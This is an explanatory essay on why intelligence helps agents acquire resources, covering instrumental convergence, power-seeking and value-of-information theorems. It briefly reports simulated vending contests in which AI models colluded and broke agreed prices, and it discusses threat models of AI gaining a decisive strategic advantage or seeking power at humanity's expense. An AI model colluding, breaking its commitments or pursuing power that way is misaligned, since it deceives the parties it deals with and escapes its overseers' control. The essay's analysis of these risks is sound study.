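# Why intelligence helps an agent gain energy and resources, and how far the advantage goes

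## What does the argument claim?

The argument is that greater intelligence helps an agent reach almost any goal, partly because a better reasoner is better at acquiring energy, matter, money and computing power, which are useful for almost anything. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The basic AI drives* (2008). The wording that critics and defenders now quote comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both were writing about machines, but the reasoning applies just as well to animals and companies.

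Suppose two operators each run one vending machine on the same street. They start with the same cash, buy from the same suppliers and want to have as much money as possible at the end of the year. One sees that a hot week is coming and orders water early, and also works out that the cheapest supplier often delivers late, so keeps a reserve. The other restocks when the machine runs empty. By December, the first operator would probably be richer, perhaps by enough to buy a second machine.

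AI companies' models now play a version of this game. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a simulated vending business for a year, copes with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and gets a score equal to its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, estimates that a strong human strategy would reach roughly $63,000. In a variant with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 ended the year ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The tools and the goal were the same for all three. Their training was not, so the ranking can't show how much of the gap came from better planning and how much from knowing more about retail, or from a greater readiness to break a deal. (GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum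 price and soon sold below it.)

### The terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A final goal is what the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants as a means to something else. Money is the final goal of the simulated vending operator and an instrumental goal for most people. Final goals can be very odd. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever.

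Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. An agent can have it without being kind or having good goals. Capability is broader and covers what an agent can achieve with given resources, using its intelligence, knowledge and skills together. Resources are inputs that serve many goals, such as energy, matter, money, computing power and time. The energy that matters is free energy, which can do useful work. A car battery can start a car, while a lake at the same temperature as the air above it cannot, even though the lake holds far more energy.

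Power is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, given its capability, resources and access to the world. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney states this in terms of probabilities, since agents rarely control outcomes outright. In his version, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

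An agent can easily have more intelligence, capability or power without having more of the other two. In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2017) answered the remark that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. He pointed out that a competent head on a body without arms or legs could not escape from lions and could only think of all the tools it would have liked to have. Such a person has intelligence but almost no power. Suppose that person instead had a healthy body and a stick, and stood next to a herder who reasons more slowly but grew up around lions and knows when they hunt. The herder would have less intelligence but more capability on that plain. A truck would then greatly increase the herder's power without changing what either person knows or how well they reason.

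The last term is expected utility, the standard way to score a choice whose result is uncertain. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an early order of water earns the vending operator $50 if the week is hot and loses $30 if it is cool, and the operator cares only about money. If the chance of heat is 60%, the order has an expected utility of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 30 = $18, and the operator should place it. An operator who wrongly puts the chance of heat at 30% calculates 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 30 = −$6 and passes up a good order.

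### Two definitions of intelligence

Bostrom defines intelligence by how an agent reasons, so whether a more intelligent agent gets more of what it wants is mostly a question about the world. It might not get more if success depends on things nobody can predict, or if thinking uses more resources than it brings in. The definition does imply a weak link between intelligence and success, because a skilled planner picks plans that look good given what the planner knows, but it doesn't imply how large the gain is.

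The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for any machine, however alien its insides, and so they looked only at results. Their informal definition is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and learning. The formal version is a weighted sum over all environments that a computer could simulate:

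Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Nobody can compute K exactly, so real tests can only approximate the score.

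Under this definition, "intelligence helps agents achieve goals" means "the ability to achieve goals helps agents achieve goals", which is true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. But the definition measures average success across many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score from Legg and Hutter because it can only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions worked scores higher, though Deep Blue would still beat it at chess. The actual world is also a single environment, so a high average does not guarantee success in it.

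Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee success in any particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "yes" wins the note, and a sensible player soon says it every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer because it was the best bet given what the player knew. Any claim that intelligence helps is therefore about expected utility, given what the agent knows.

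Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes a position between the two. Chen finds that definitions based on prediction alone don't explain how predictions lead to benefits, and therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately plus the ability to benefit from the predictions. Separating these abilities is useful, since someone can foresee a flood and have no way to leave the valley. But counting the second ability as part of intelligence again makes it partly true by definition that intelligence benefits an agent.

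The choice of definition affects arguments about AI. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the claim that machines will far surpass people needs "general intelligence", while the claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal needs only "instrumental intelligence", so the two claims can't be combined as premises of one argument. Häggström (2021) agrees that their reconstruction captures an important part of how researchers think about the risk, but defends the argument against this criticism.

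### The argument, step by step

With Bostrom's definition in place, the argument has four steps.

1. Better reasoning improves choices. An agent that predicts more accurately and compares more plans will, on average, pick actions that serve its goals better. The mistaken weather forecast above cost its owner $18 in expectation.
2. Resources widen the choices available. An operator with $5,000 can do everything an operator with $500 can do, by leaving the rest in the bank, and a good deal besides. In the talk he gave on his paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, named space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources that help with almost all goals.
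3. Better reasoning helps to obtain resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, lists ways to do it that include trade, exploration, better sensors and new ways to use what is already there, such as solar and fusion energy. The list also includes theft.
4. Resources can buy more reasoning. Omohundro's standing example is a robot that wants only to win chess games. Computing power lets it run its algorithms for longer, and money pays for chess books and tutors.

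Step 4 leads back to step 1 in a loop, since better choices bring in resources and some of those resources go into improving later choices. The steps do not establish how fast this loop runs, or whether it speeds up or dies away. They are also only tendencies. Bostrom notes, for instance, that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own.

None of the four steps refers to the agent's final goal, so they would stay the same if that goal were counting sand on Boracay instead of chess. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals share many instrumental goals.

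### Four claims that people run together

The weakest claim is that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent can expect to achieve its goals better. This compares an agent with a less intelligent version of itself and involves no opponent.

A further claim is that a more intelligent agent beats a less capable rival when both want the same thing, even if the rival started earlier or owns more. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, suggests that a sufficiently superhuman agent could win from far behind, as a superhuman Go player might beat the best human despite giving away two stones at the start. The page extends the idea to an AI that, given a machine for making proteins and a 72-hour head start, defeats the world's combined armed forces. Go has fixed rules that both players know, and how far the analogy applies to wars and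 markets is an empirical question.

The returns to intelligence are how much more an agent achieves with each further increase in intelligence. These returns can be small even if intelligence is useful. Suppose a vending operator's first improvement in planning adds $1,000 a year, the next adds $500, the next $250, and so on, halving each time. Every improvement helps, but together they never add more than $2,000 a year. Arbital uses the term "intelligence explosion" only for the opposite case, in which each amount of self-improvement triggers a larger one and this continues for some time.

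Whether capable agents will in fact seek resources is a further question. Bostrom argues that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent has several goals at once, and a means that serves one may undermine another.

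The bank example shows that a resource's usefulness gives an agent a reason to seek it, but that other reasons can outweigh this one. It does not show that agents will leave resources alone, since Thorstad is happy to be paid every month. An agent could also hoard money that is of no use to it, because it mistakenly believes the money will be useful.

### Where the argument comes from

Before either paper, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had suggested that a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Omohundro (2007) generalized this idea and listed resource acquisition alongside efficiency, self-preservation and creativity. The 2008 paper called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

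Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. He also paired the convergence thesis with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If both are right, a highly intelligent machine need not share any human values, but observers could still guess some of what it would try to get.

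That pairing is why people who worry about catastrophe from AI care about the argument. In Tarsney's account of the reasoning, if most final goals give an agent a reason to gain power, then agents tend to seek power by default. Developers could not be very confident, before releasing a new agent, that training had removed this tendency. An agent with superhuman capabilities that wanted power might get it at humanity's expense.

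The worry that an agent could permanently disempower humanity depends on strong forms of all four claims. If intelligence were merely useful, it would make an agent running a vending business somewhat richer. For a catastrophe, the agent must also prevail against people who oppose it, and its returns to intelligence must be large enough to produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets one agent overcome all opposition. It must also pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad treats this as a much stronger claim than the claim that agents will pursue power to an ordinary degree, and thinks the leading arguments fail to establish it. Tarsney defends some truth in the idea that power serves most goals, but does not defend the whole argument, partly because it remains unclear how hard it will be to train agents not to seek power.

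## Why would a better reasoner do better at almost any goal?

The claim that intelligence is useful is the weakest of the four and has the simplest argument. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) suggested that rational agents are devices for turning resources into expected utility. One agent might use its resources to earn money and another to promote world peace. Either could achieve more by acquiring more resources or wasting less, and a better reasoner has an advantage at both.

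Some waste comes from circular preferences. Omohundro describes someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person could drive around the three cities forever, using up fuel and time, because each leg would seem like an improvement. Omohundro also recalls a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival, attacked it for hours, and came back every day for a month. The bird's ancestors had presumably gained from driving off rivals but had never encountered a shiny bumper. An agent that could inspect and change its own reasoning might find and fix a fault like this before it wasted anything.

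Bostrom adds that better technology, at its simplest, lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. A software agent with a faster algorithm can do more thinking on the same chips, and an agent that builds things benefits from engineering that uses less material and energy. Both have to weigh these gains against the effort and resources needed to find the technology, learn to use it and make it work with what they already have. Whether a technology is an improvement also depends on the agent's goals. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their trade may have had good reasons to oppose them.

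### Why energy is special

All physical work and all ordinary computation use free energy. Omohundro's other basic resources are space, time and matter. An agent can reuse space and matter. A workshop that has made chairs can make tables next, and a factory can melt down old steel, although the melting takes free energy. An agent can't reuse free energy, so a litre of petrol moves a car only once. It can't reuse time either, but it can partly make up for a shortage by running more machines at once, which also takes energy.

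Reasoning uses the same energy supply as action. Omohundro's chess robot draws on one battery both to work out a move and to lift the bishop. He noted that a computer can in principle carry out a computation without increasing entropy, the physical measure of disorder, if every step can run backwards. Ordinary computers don't work like this, so thinking leaves an agent that runs on one with less energy for other uses.

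Many activities need energy, so an observer can sometimes recognize an effort to get energy without knowing its purpose. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a page on an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical visitor to a distant planet who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The visitor can't tell whether the builders made cars or computers, but can reasonably guess that they wanted to move materials and energy efficiently. On Earth, an agent that can trade may never need to collect energy directly, since money can buy electricity and most other things.

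### More options

A simple inequality explains why extra resources should be at least harmless. Suppose A is the set of actions an agent can take now. It then gains some new actions without paying for them or losing any of the old ones, and B is the larger set. If EU is expected utility, then:

max EU(b) over all b in B ≥ max EU(a) over all a in A

B still contains the best action in A, so an agent that dislikes all the new actions can do what it would have done without them. The vending operator's early order of water had an expected value of $18. The operator can ignore a new plan worth $10, but a new plan worth $25 raises the best attainable value to $25.

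The two sides can also be equal, and then the new resources are useless. Someone who wants only to sit by a river gets nothing from owning a second vending machine. The GreaterWrong page gives a stronger condition, which is sufficient for an agent to have a use for every joule it can get: for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. The goal "make as many paperclips as possible" probably meets this condition. The page's exception is an agent that wants to keep its side effects small and has a goal it can reach with limited effort in a limited area.

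Bostrom argues that an agent can have a use for more resources even when its goal looks limited. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth far less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to keep checking if it gives up nothing to get the resources and has nothing better to do. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences, or computers that work out how to run the planet better.

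How strong a reason an agent has to acquire resources depends on its technology as well as its goal. Bostrom expects resources to become radically easier to acquire as technology improves, because a single spacecraft that can copy itself could open up a large part of the universe after one launch. An agent without such technology may often find that gathering more isn't worth the effort, and one that starts late may find that its competitors have already taken everything.

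Getting, keeping and comparing real options also takes effort and resources. And the inequality is about the best result an agent could get, while a poor reasoner may choose something else. Suppose a salesman offers the vending operator an ice-cream freezer. The operator thinks it will bring in $40, but on average it would lose $100. The best attainable value is still $18, but the operator buys the freezer and is $118 worse off in expectation. Resources affect how good the best available plan is, and intelligence affects whether the agent finds it, so extra options tend to be worth more to a good reasoner. In a milder example from the GreaterWrong page, you could get to San Francisco by paying one seller $20,000 for a flight or another seller $400.

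The inequality also depends on everyone else's behaviour staying fixed. A shopkeeper may get a better deal if customers can see that he has no authority to lower the price, because they won't bother to haggle. Bostrom mentions such commitments among the reasons an agent might prefer to know less or think less well.

### How much thinking is worth paying for

If thinking and acting draw on the same energy, an agent has to divide it between them. Omohundro calls the general rule the resource balance principle and explains it with the heart and lungs. A bigger heart pumps more blood and bigger lungs take in more air, but the chest has limited space. If a little extra space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the body would work better with a larger heart and smaller lungs. In the best design, a little extra space would do equal good in either organ.

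Omohundro applies this rule to memory too. An agent that meets a tiger should probably keep a detailed record of what it learned, since that could save its life. It can compress less useful memories, and it has no practical reason to keep a memory that will never affect another decision.

Here is the same rule with numbers. An agent has 100 units of energy, spends c units on thinking about where to look for food, and spends the remaining 100 − c on gathering it. Suppose its yield is:

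Y = c^0.3 × (100 − c)^0.7

The yield is in baskets of food, say, so it can't be compared directly with the energy spent. An agent that only thinks gathers nothing, and in this example one that never thinks also finds nothing. Between these extremes, one more unit of thinking adds about 0.3 × Y/c baskets and one more unit of gathering adds about 0.7 × Y/(100 − c). At the best split, the two are equal:

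0.3/c = 0.7/(100 − c)

Multiplying out gives 30 − 0.3c = 0.7c, so c = 30.

| Energy for thinking | Energy for gathering | Yield in baskets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 46.6 |
| 30 | 70 | 54.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 30.3 |

An agent that spends 10 units on thinking should think more, and an agent that spends 50 should think less, even though its plans would get worse. The exponents are invented. Where food is easy to find, 0.1 and 0.9 might be more realistic. The agent should then spend only 10 units on thinking.

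An agent can think better without spending more energy on thinking. Suppose a second agent gets twice as much thinking out of each unit of energy. Its yield is 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as high at every split, so it should still spend 30 units on thinking, but it brings home about 67 baskets instead of 54. Better thinking helps, but the gain can be modest. Even an agent that got ten times as much thinking from each unit would only about double its yield, because it would still have to walk to the food and carry it back.

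### When more intelligence isn't worth having

Bostrom expects many kinds of agents to want better reasoning, but he lists several reasons why a particular agent might not. One concerns inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will stay dry. A bookmaker offers two tickets at $5.50 each, one that pays $10 if it rains and one that pays $10 if it doesn't. This person values each ticket at $6, so both look like bargains. But together they cost $11 and always pay $10, so the bookmaker is certain to make $1 by selling both. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

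Bostrom argues that an agent doesn't always need to fix its inconsistencies. Someone who never meets a clever bookmaker, or who refuses all bets, loses little by having them and saves the effort of fixing them. Omohundro, by contrast, expects self-improving systems to look for vulnerabilities in every situation they can foresee and remove as many as possible, until they behave like the rational agents of economic theory. But his own resource balance principle is a reason to stop sooner. If a repair costs $50 in computing time and would prevent a $1 loss once every ten years, the agent should leave the fault alone. The two positions differ less if repairs cost very little or if other agents are actively looking for mistakes to exploit.

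Someone with a good accountant can pay the right tax without understanding tax law, which illustrates Bostrom's point about expert advice. The task still requires intelligence, but the accountant supplies it, and the client needs only enough judgement to pick a good accountant. An agent may even value ignorance for its own sake, like a reader who doesn't want to know how a novel ends.

Bostrom's best example is the sea squirt. Its larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself there for good. From then on it has much less need to process information, and it digests part of its own brain. (Academics, Bostrom adds, sometimes notice something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

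At the other extreme, he thinks more intelligence could be enormously valuable to an agent that has open-ended goals and could become the first superintelligence, since it might then gain a decisive strategic advantage. Most agents fall between this one and the sea squirt, so the value of more intelligence to them depends on their goals, their surroundings and the resources the extra thinking uses.

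### Better algorithms instead of more chips

AI development is a measurable case of intelligence substituting for a resource. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and a developer can get a more capable model by paying for more operations or by finding an algorithm that uses each one better.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then modelled a system's capability C in terms of F, the number of operations in its training:

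C = k × log F + b

In this equation, k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Newer models usually have both more computation and better algorithms, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The researchers therefore estimated k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family shared the same algorithms and data, so differences in computation could account for differences in capability. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is roughly 6, so the computation needed for a given level of capability fell about sixfold each year.

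The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from no saving to a fiftyfold saving each year depending on the model family, mainly because k is much lower for the LLaMA 3.1 models than for the other two families. The central figures also imply that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year with no increase in computation. The frontier actually rose by about 0.55 units a year, so on these figures better algorithms account for a little over half of the progress.

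In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The intelligence that substituted for computing power came partly from the company's researchers and partly from the AI systems that now help them.

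None of this has made computing power less desirable. Kaplan still describes it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that presumably went on running models for customers. But better algorithms can also be a reason to buy more chips, because they make each chip more productive, and researchers need chips to test new ones. A chip that is testing ideas can't train the next model at the same time, so a developer faces a version of the choice between thinking and gathering.

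Many of the best ideas also need a lot of computation before they help much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of a network on each input. Using made-up numbers, he supposes that the design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a training run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Davidson doubts that this effect would slow a rapid, software-driven rise in AI capabilities much. But a developer with clever researchers and very few chips would get only the 1.1-fold improvement from the same idea.

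## What is better information worth?

A skilled planner with no information about the world will still plan badly, so the advantage of intelligence depends partly on what an agent can find out. Decision theorists define the value of information as the agent's expected utility if it learns something before choosing, minus its expected utility if it chooses now.

Suppose a gas company has the right to drill at one site. A well costs 40 and pays 100 if it is good and nothing if it is dry (the units could be thousands of dollars). The company estimates that the chance of a good well is 0.3. Drilling is worth 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10 on average and doing nothing is worth 0, so the company shouldn't drill.

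A surveyor now offers a survey that is always right. Three times in ten it will find a good well, and the company will drill and make 60. Otherwise the company won't drill and will keep its money. With the survey, the company makes 0.3 × 60 = 18 on average, compared with 0 without it, so the survey is worth buying at any price below 18.

The same survey would be worth less to a company that was already fairly sure the well would be good. If the chance of a good well were 0.9, the company would drill anyway and expect to make 50. A perfect survey would raise this only to 54, by letting the company avoid the one well in ten that would be dry. The survey is worth most, 24, when the chance is 0.4, because drilling and not drilling then have the same expected value.

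Real surveys are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one is right 80% of the time at both good and dry sites, and imagine 1,000 sites like the company's. About 300 are good, and the survey comes back positive at 240 of them. It also comes back positive at 140 of the 700 dry ones. Drilling at all 380 positive sites costs 15,200 and brings in 24,000, a profit of 8,800, so the survey is worth 8.8 per site.

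### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates correctly, and raises it only if some result would change the agent's choice. An agent updates correctly if, after seeing a result, it adopts the probabilities it already held conditional on that result. For the 80% survey, the chance of a good well should rise from 30% to about 63% after a positive result and fall to about 10% after a negative one. The table shows the average value of each choice at those probabilities.

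| | Positive result (chance 0.38) | Negative result (chance 0.62) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 23.2 | −30.3 | −10 |
| Don't drill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice after each result | 23.2 | 0 | 8.8 |

The proof takes three steps.

1. Take the action that the agent would choose with no information. Its expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely the results are. The "Average" column applies this rule to drilling and to not drilling.
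2. Whatever the result, the agent can still choose that action. The best action after each result is therefore at least as good, given that result, as the original choice.
3. Average over the results. Learning first must be worth at least as much as choosing now.

If P(k) is the probability of result k, and U(a, k) is the expected utility of action a after that result, then:

Σ P(k) × max U(a, k) ≥ max Σ P(k) × U(a, k)

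The sums run over the results and the maximums over the actions. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains that the average of the maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average. The two are equal if a single action is best after every result; otherwise, learning is worth strictly more than not learning.

This is close to the earlier inequality about extra options. Ye argues in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that gaining evidence amounts to gaining available plans. Without a survey, the company can drill or not drill. With one, it can also plan to drill only if the result is positive (worth 8.8 on average) or only if it is negative (worth −18.8).

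The theorem is about averages, so a particular piece of information can still do harm. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that evidence can be true and still misleading. For example, at 14% of all sites the 80% survey comes back positive but the well is dry, and the company loses 40 that it would have kept without the survey.

Good wrote his proof in reply to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. Its probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it differs from its probability given everything you know about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticizing, both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence, so it isn't obvious why you should base your bet on the second. Good answered that you can expect to do better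 by using all your evidence. He treated the evidence you already have as a record, and looking through it as one more free observation.

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published much the same answer in 1931. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes how she compared two versions of a series of bets, one with more information than the other. In Torsell's illustration, the coins in a bag land heads half the time on average, but the red ones land heads 80% of the time and the blue ones 30%. A bettor who sees each coin's colour can always place the bet that a less informed bettor would place, and has a reason to switch only when another bet has a higher expected gain. Hosiasson considered only this kind of repeated bet, while Good's proof covers decisions in general. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had also sketched a version of the argument in the 1920s, on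 two manuscript pages that Skyrms discusses in *The Value of Knowledge*.

### When a survey is too poor to use

Suppose the survey is right only 60% of the time. Among the 1,000 sites, it now comes back positive at 180 good ones and 280 dry ones, so about 39% of the positive sites are good. A positive result raises the company's estimate from 30% to 39%, but the company needs a chance of at least 40% to break even. Since it shouldn't drill after either result, the survey doesn't affect its decision and is worth nothing.

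Quality therefore has a threshold. If the survey is right a fraction r of the time, drilling on a positive result brings in 30r per site and costs 40 × (0.3r + 0.7(1 − r)). The difference is 46r − 28, which is above zero only if r is more than about 0.61. (A survey that is wrong 80% of the time is worth 8.8 again, provided the company knows this and drills where the result is negative.)

*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) gives the general version. Any current choice stays best under a certain set of beliefs. For the company, that set is every chance of a good well from 0 to 40%. Information has no value if it is certain to leave the agent's beliefs inside the set. Otherwise, its value is at most a constant times how far outside the set it moves those beliefs on average.

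A poor reasoner can lose money by using the 60% survey. Suppose a second company thinks "right 60% of the time" means a positive result gives a 60% chance of a good well. It expects each positive site to make 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20, so it drills. Over 1,000 sites, it would pay 18,400 to drill 460 wells and get back 18,000, an average loss of 0.4 per site. The mistake is a version of the base rate fallacy, in which people neglect how common something was to begin with. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* lists it among the well-documented ways in which people fail to update correctly.

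So the same data are worth more to a better reasoner, although the gap here is small. With the 80% survey there is no gap, because both companies drill on a positive result and both gain 8.8. But a geologist has to interpret seismic recordings to get a positive or negative result. If one geologist reads them correctly 80% of the time and another 60%, the same recordings are worth 8.8 to the first one's employer and nothing to the second's. Even a perfect reading would be worth only 18, so no amount of intelligence could add more than that to this decision by working out whether the well is good.

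### Comparing two sources

The 80% survey is better than the 60% survey for every decision about whether a site is good. In 1951 the mathematician David Blackwell showed that one source is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone who had only the first could imitate the second by adding random noise. In an example from Ye, a teacher writes down the date of an exam, and Ben, who has poor eyesight, copies the note. Ben's copy can't be more informative about the date than the teacher's note.

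The company could turn the 80% survey into a 60% survey by reversing a third of its results at random. The new results would be right 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of the time. It couldn't turn the 60% survey into an 80% one, because the noise must not depend on whether the well is good. (If it did, it would itself be information about the well.)

Blackwell's ordering ranks one source at least as high as another if the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when the first source is worth at least as much in every decision, whatever the payoffs and the starting probabilities. Half of the theorem is easy to see, because an agent with the first source can always garble it and then act as an agent with the second would, so it never has to do worse.

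Many pairs of sources have no ranking. Suppose survey A is positive at every good site, but also at half of the dry ones. Survey B is never positive at a dry site, but it misses half of the good ones. Here is what each is worth at the company's site, and at a site where drilling costs only 10:

| | Drilling costs 40 | Drilling costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey A | 4 | 3.5 |
| Survey B | 9 | 0 |

When drilling is expensive, the company mainly needs to avoid dry wells, so survey B is better. When drilling is cheap, the company would drill even after a negative result from B, so B is useless and A is better. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose B in both cases, because B is right at 85% of sites and A at only 65%.

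Which source is more informative also depends on the question. Ye notes that a 90% reliable weather forecast is more informative about the weather than an 80% reliable one, but less informative about what the 80% forecaster will predict.

### Where the theorem fails

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that information can hurt its owner because other people react to it. Information can sometimes hurt even an agent with no rivals.

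Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's proof to vague evidence, which makes a proposition more likely without making it certain. For example, a geologist may come away from a faint recording only somewhat more confident that there is gas, without being able to say exactly what she saw.

**Cost** is the most common exception. The 80% survey is informative but isn't worth buying for 10. Time matters too, and as Neth remarks, nobody thinks you should deliberate for long before braking at a red light. These cases are consistent with the theorem, since Good claimed only that free information does no harm. An agent should compare the value of information with the money and time needed to get it.

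**Imprecise probabilities** cause more trouble. Some philosophers think that an agent with very little evidence should have a range of probabilities rather than an exact one. Bradley and Steele illustrate the problem with marbles in two urns, and the example also works with wells. Suppose two fields have ten sites each. Ten of the twenty sites are good, but the company has no idea how they are divided between the fields. A coin toss will pick the field, and a random draw will pick the site within it.

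The chance of a good well is exactly 0.5, so drilling is worth 10 on average. Suppose someone offers to tell the company which field the coin toss selected. Once it knows, the chance of a good well could be anything from 0 to 1, because that field might contain all of the good sites or none, and the average value of drilling could be anything from −40 to 60. If the company always picks the option with the best worst case, it will refuse to drill and get 0. It can foresee this, so it would pay up to 10 not to be told.

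That looks absurd, and there are at least three replies. One is to insist on exact probabilities. A company that treats the two fields alike will still put the chance at 0.5 after it learns which one the coin picked, so the news neither harms nor helps it. A second reply, which Bradley and Steele prefer, is to keep the ranges but drop the worst-case rule. Under their more permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless another option is better under every probability in the range. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits paying to avoid it.

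The third reply also keeps the worst-case rule. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that, under this rule, information can have negative value only if the agent has to act on what it learns and can't commit in advance to a policy that ignores it. For example, a company that could bind itself to drill in whichever field the coin picked would not be worse off for learning which field that was.

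For most agents, **doubt about their own updating** is probably the more serious problem. Good's proof requires an agent to be certain that it will update correctly. Suppose a company has a free 60% survey and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will overreact to a positive result and drill. Its expected loss from overreacting is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and it gains nothing if it doesn't overreact. It should therefore refuse the survey, even if it would not in fact have overreacted.

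Neth shows that the same can happen when the information is useful. In his example, Ann can see one toss of a coin with an unknown bias before she bets on the next toss. If she interprets the first toss correctly, she can make a bet worth a third of a dollar on average. If she reads too much into it, she will make a reckless bet that loses $2 on average. Ann does better not to look if she thinks her chance of overreacting is more than 1/7. Neth similarly explains why teachers grade papers without seeing the names and why some investors avoid checking their shares every day. He adds that any physical agent, including an AI, can malfunction in this way.

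Neth also proves that such doubts can never raise the value of information, as long as the expected mistakes are unrelated to which action is best. Ye replies by restricting the principle to agents that are certain they will respond rationally. This preserves the principle but doesn't help Ann, though she could write down before the toss which bet she will make after each result. Neth's result is another reason to think that better reasoners get more from information. Reliable updating is part of reasoning well, and an agent that can count on updating reliably has less reason to turn down free evidence.

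The result also weakens a popular argument for expected utility theory. Critics object to some rival theories, including one that the philosopher Lara Buchak designed for risk-averse agents, because an agent following them must sometimes refuse free evidence. But an agent that maximizes expected utility must sometimes do the same if it doubts itself.

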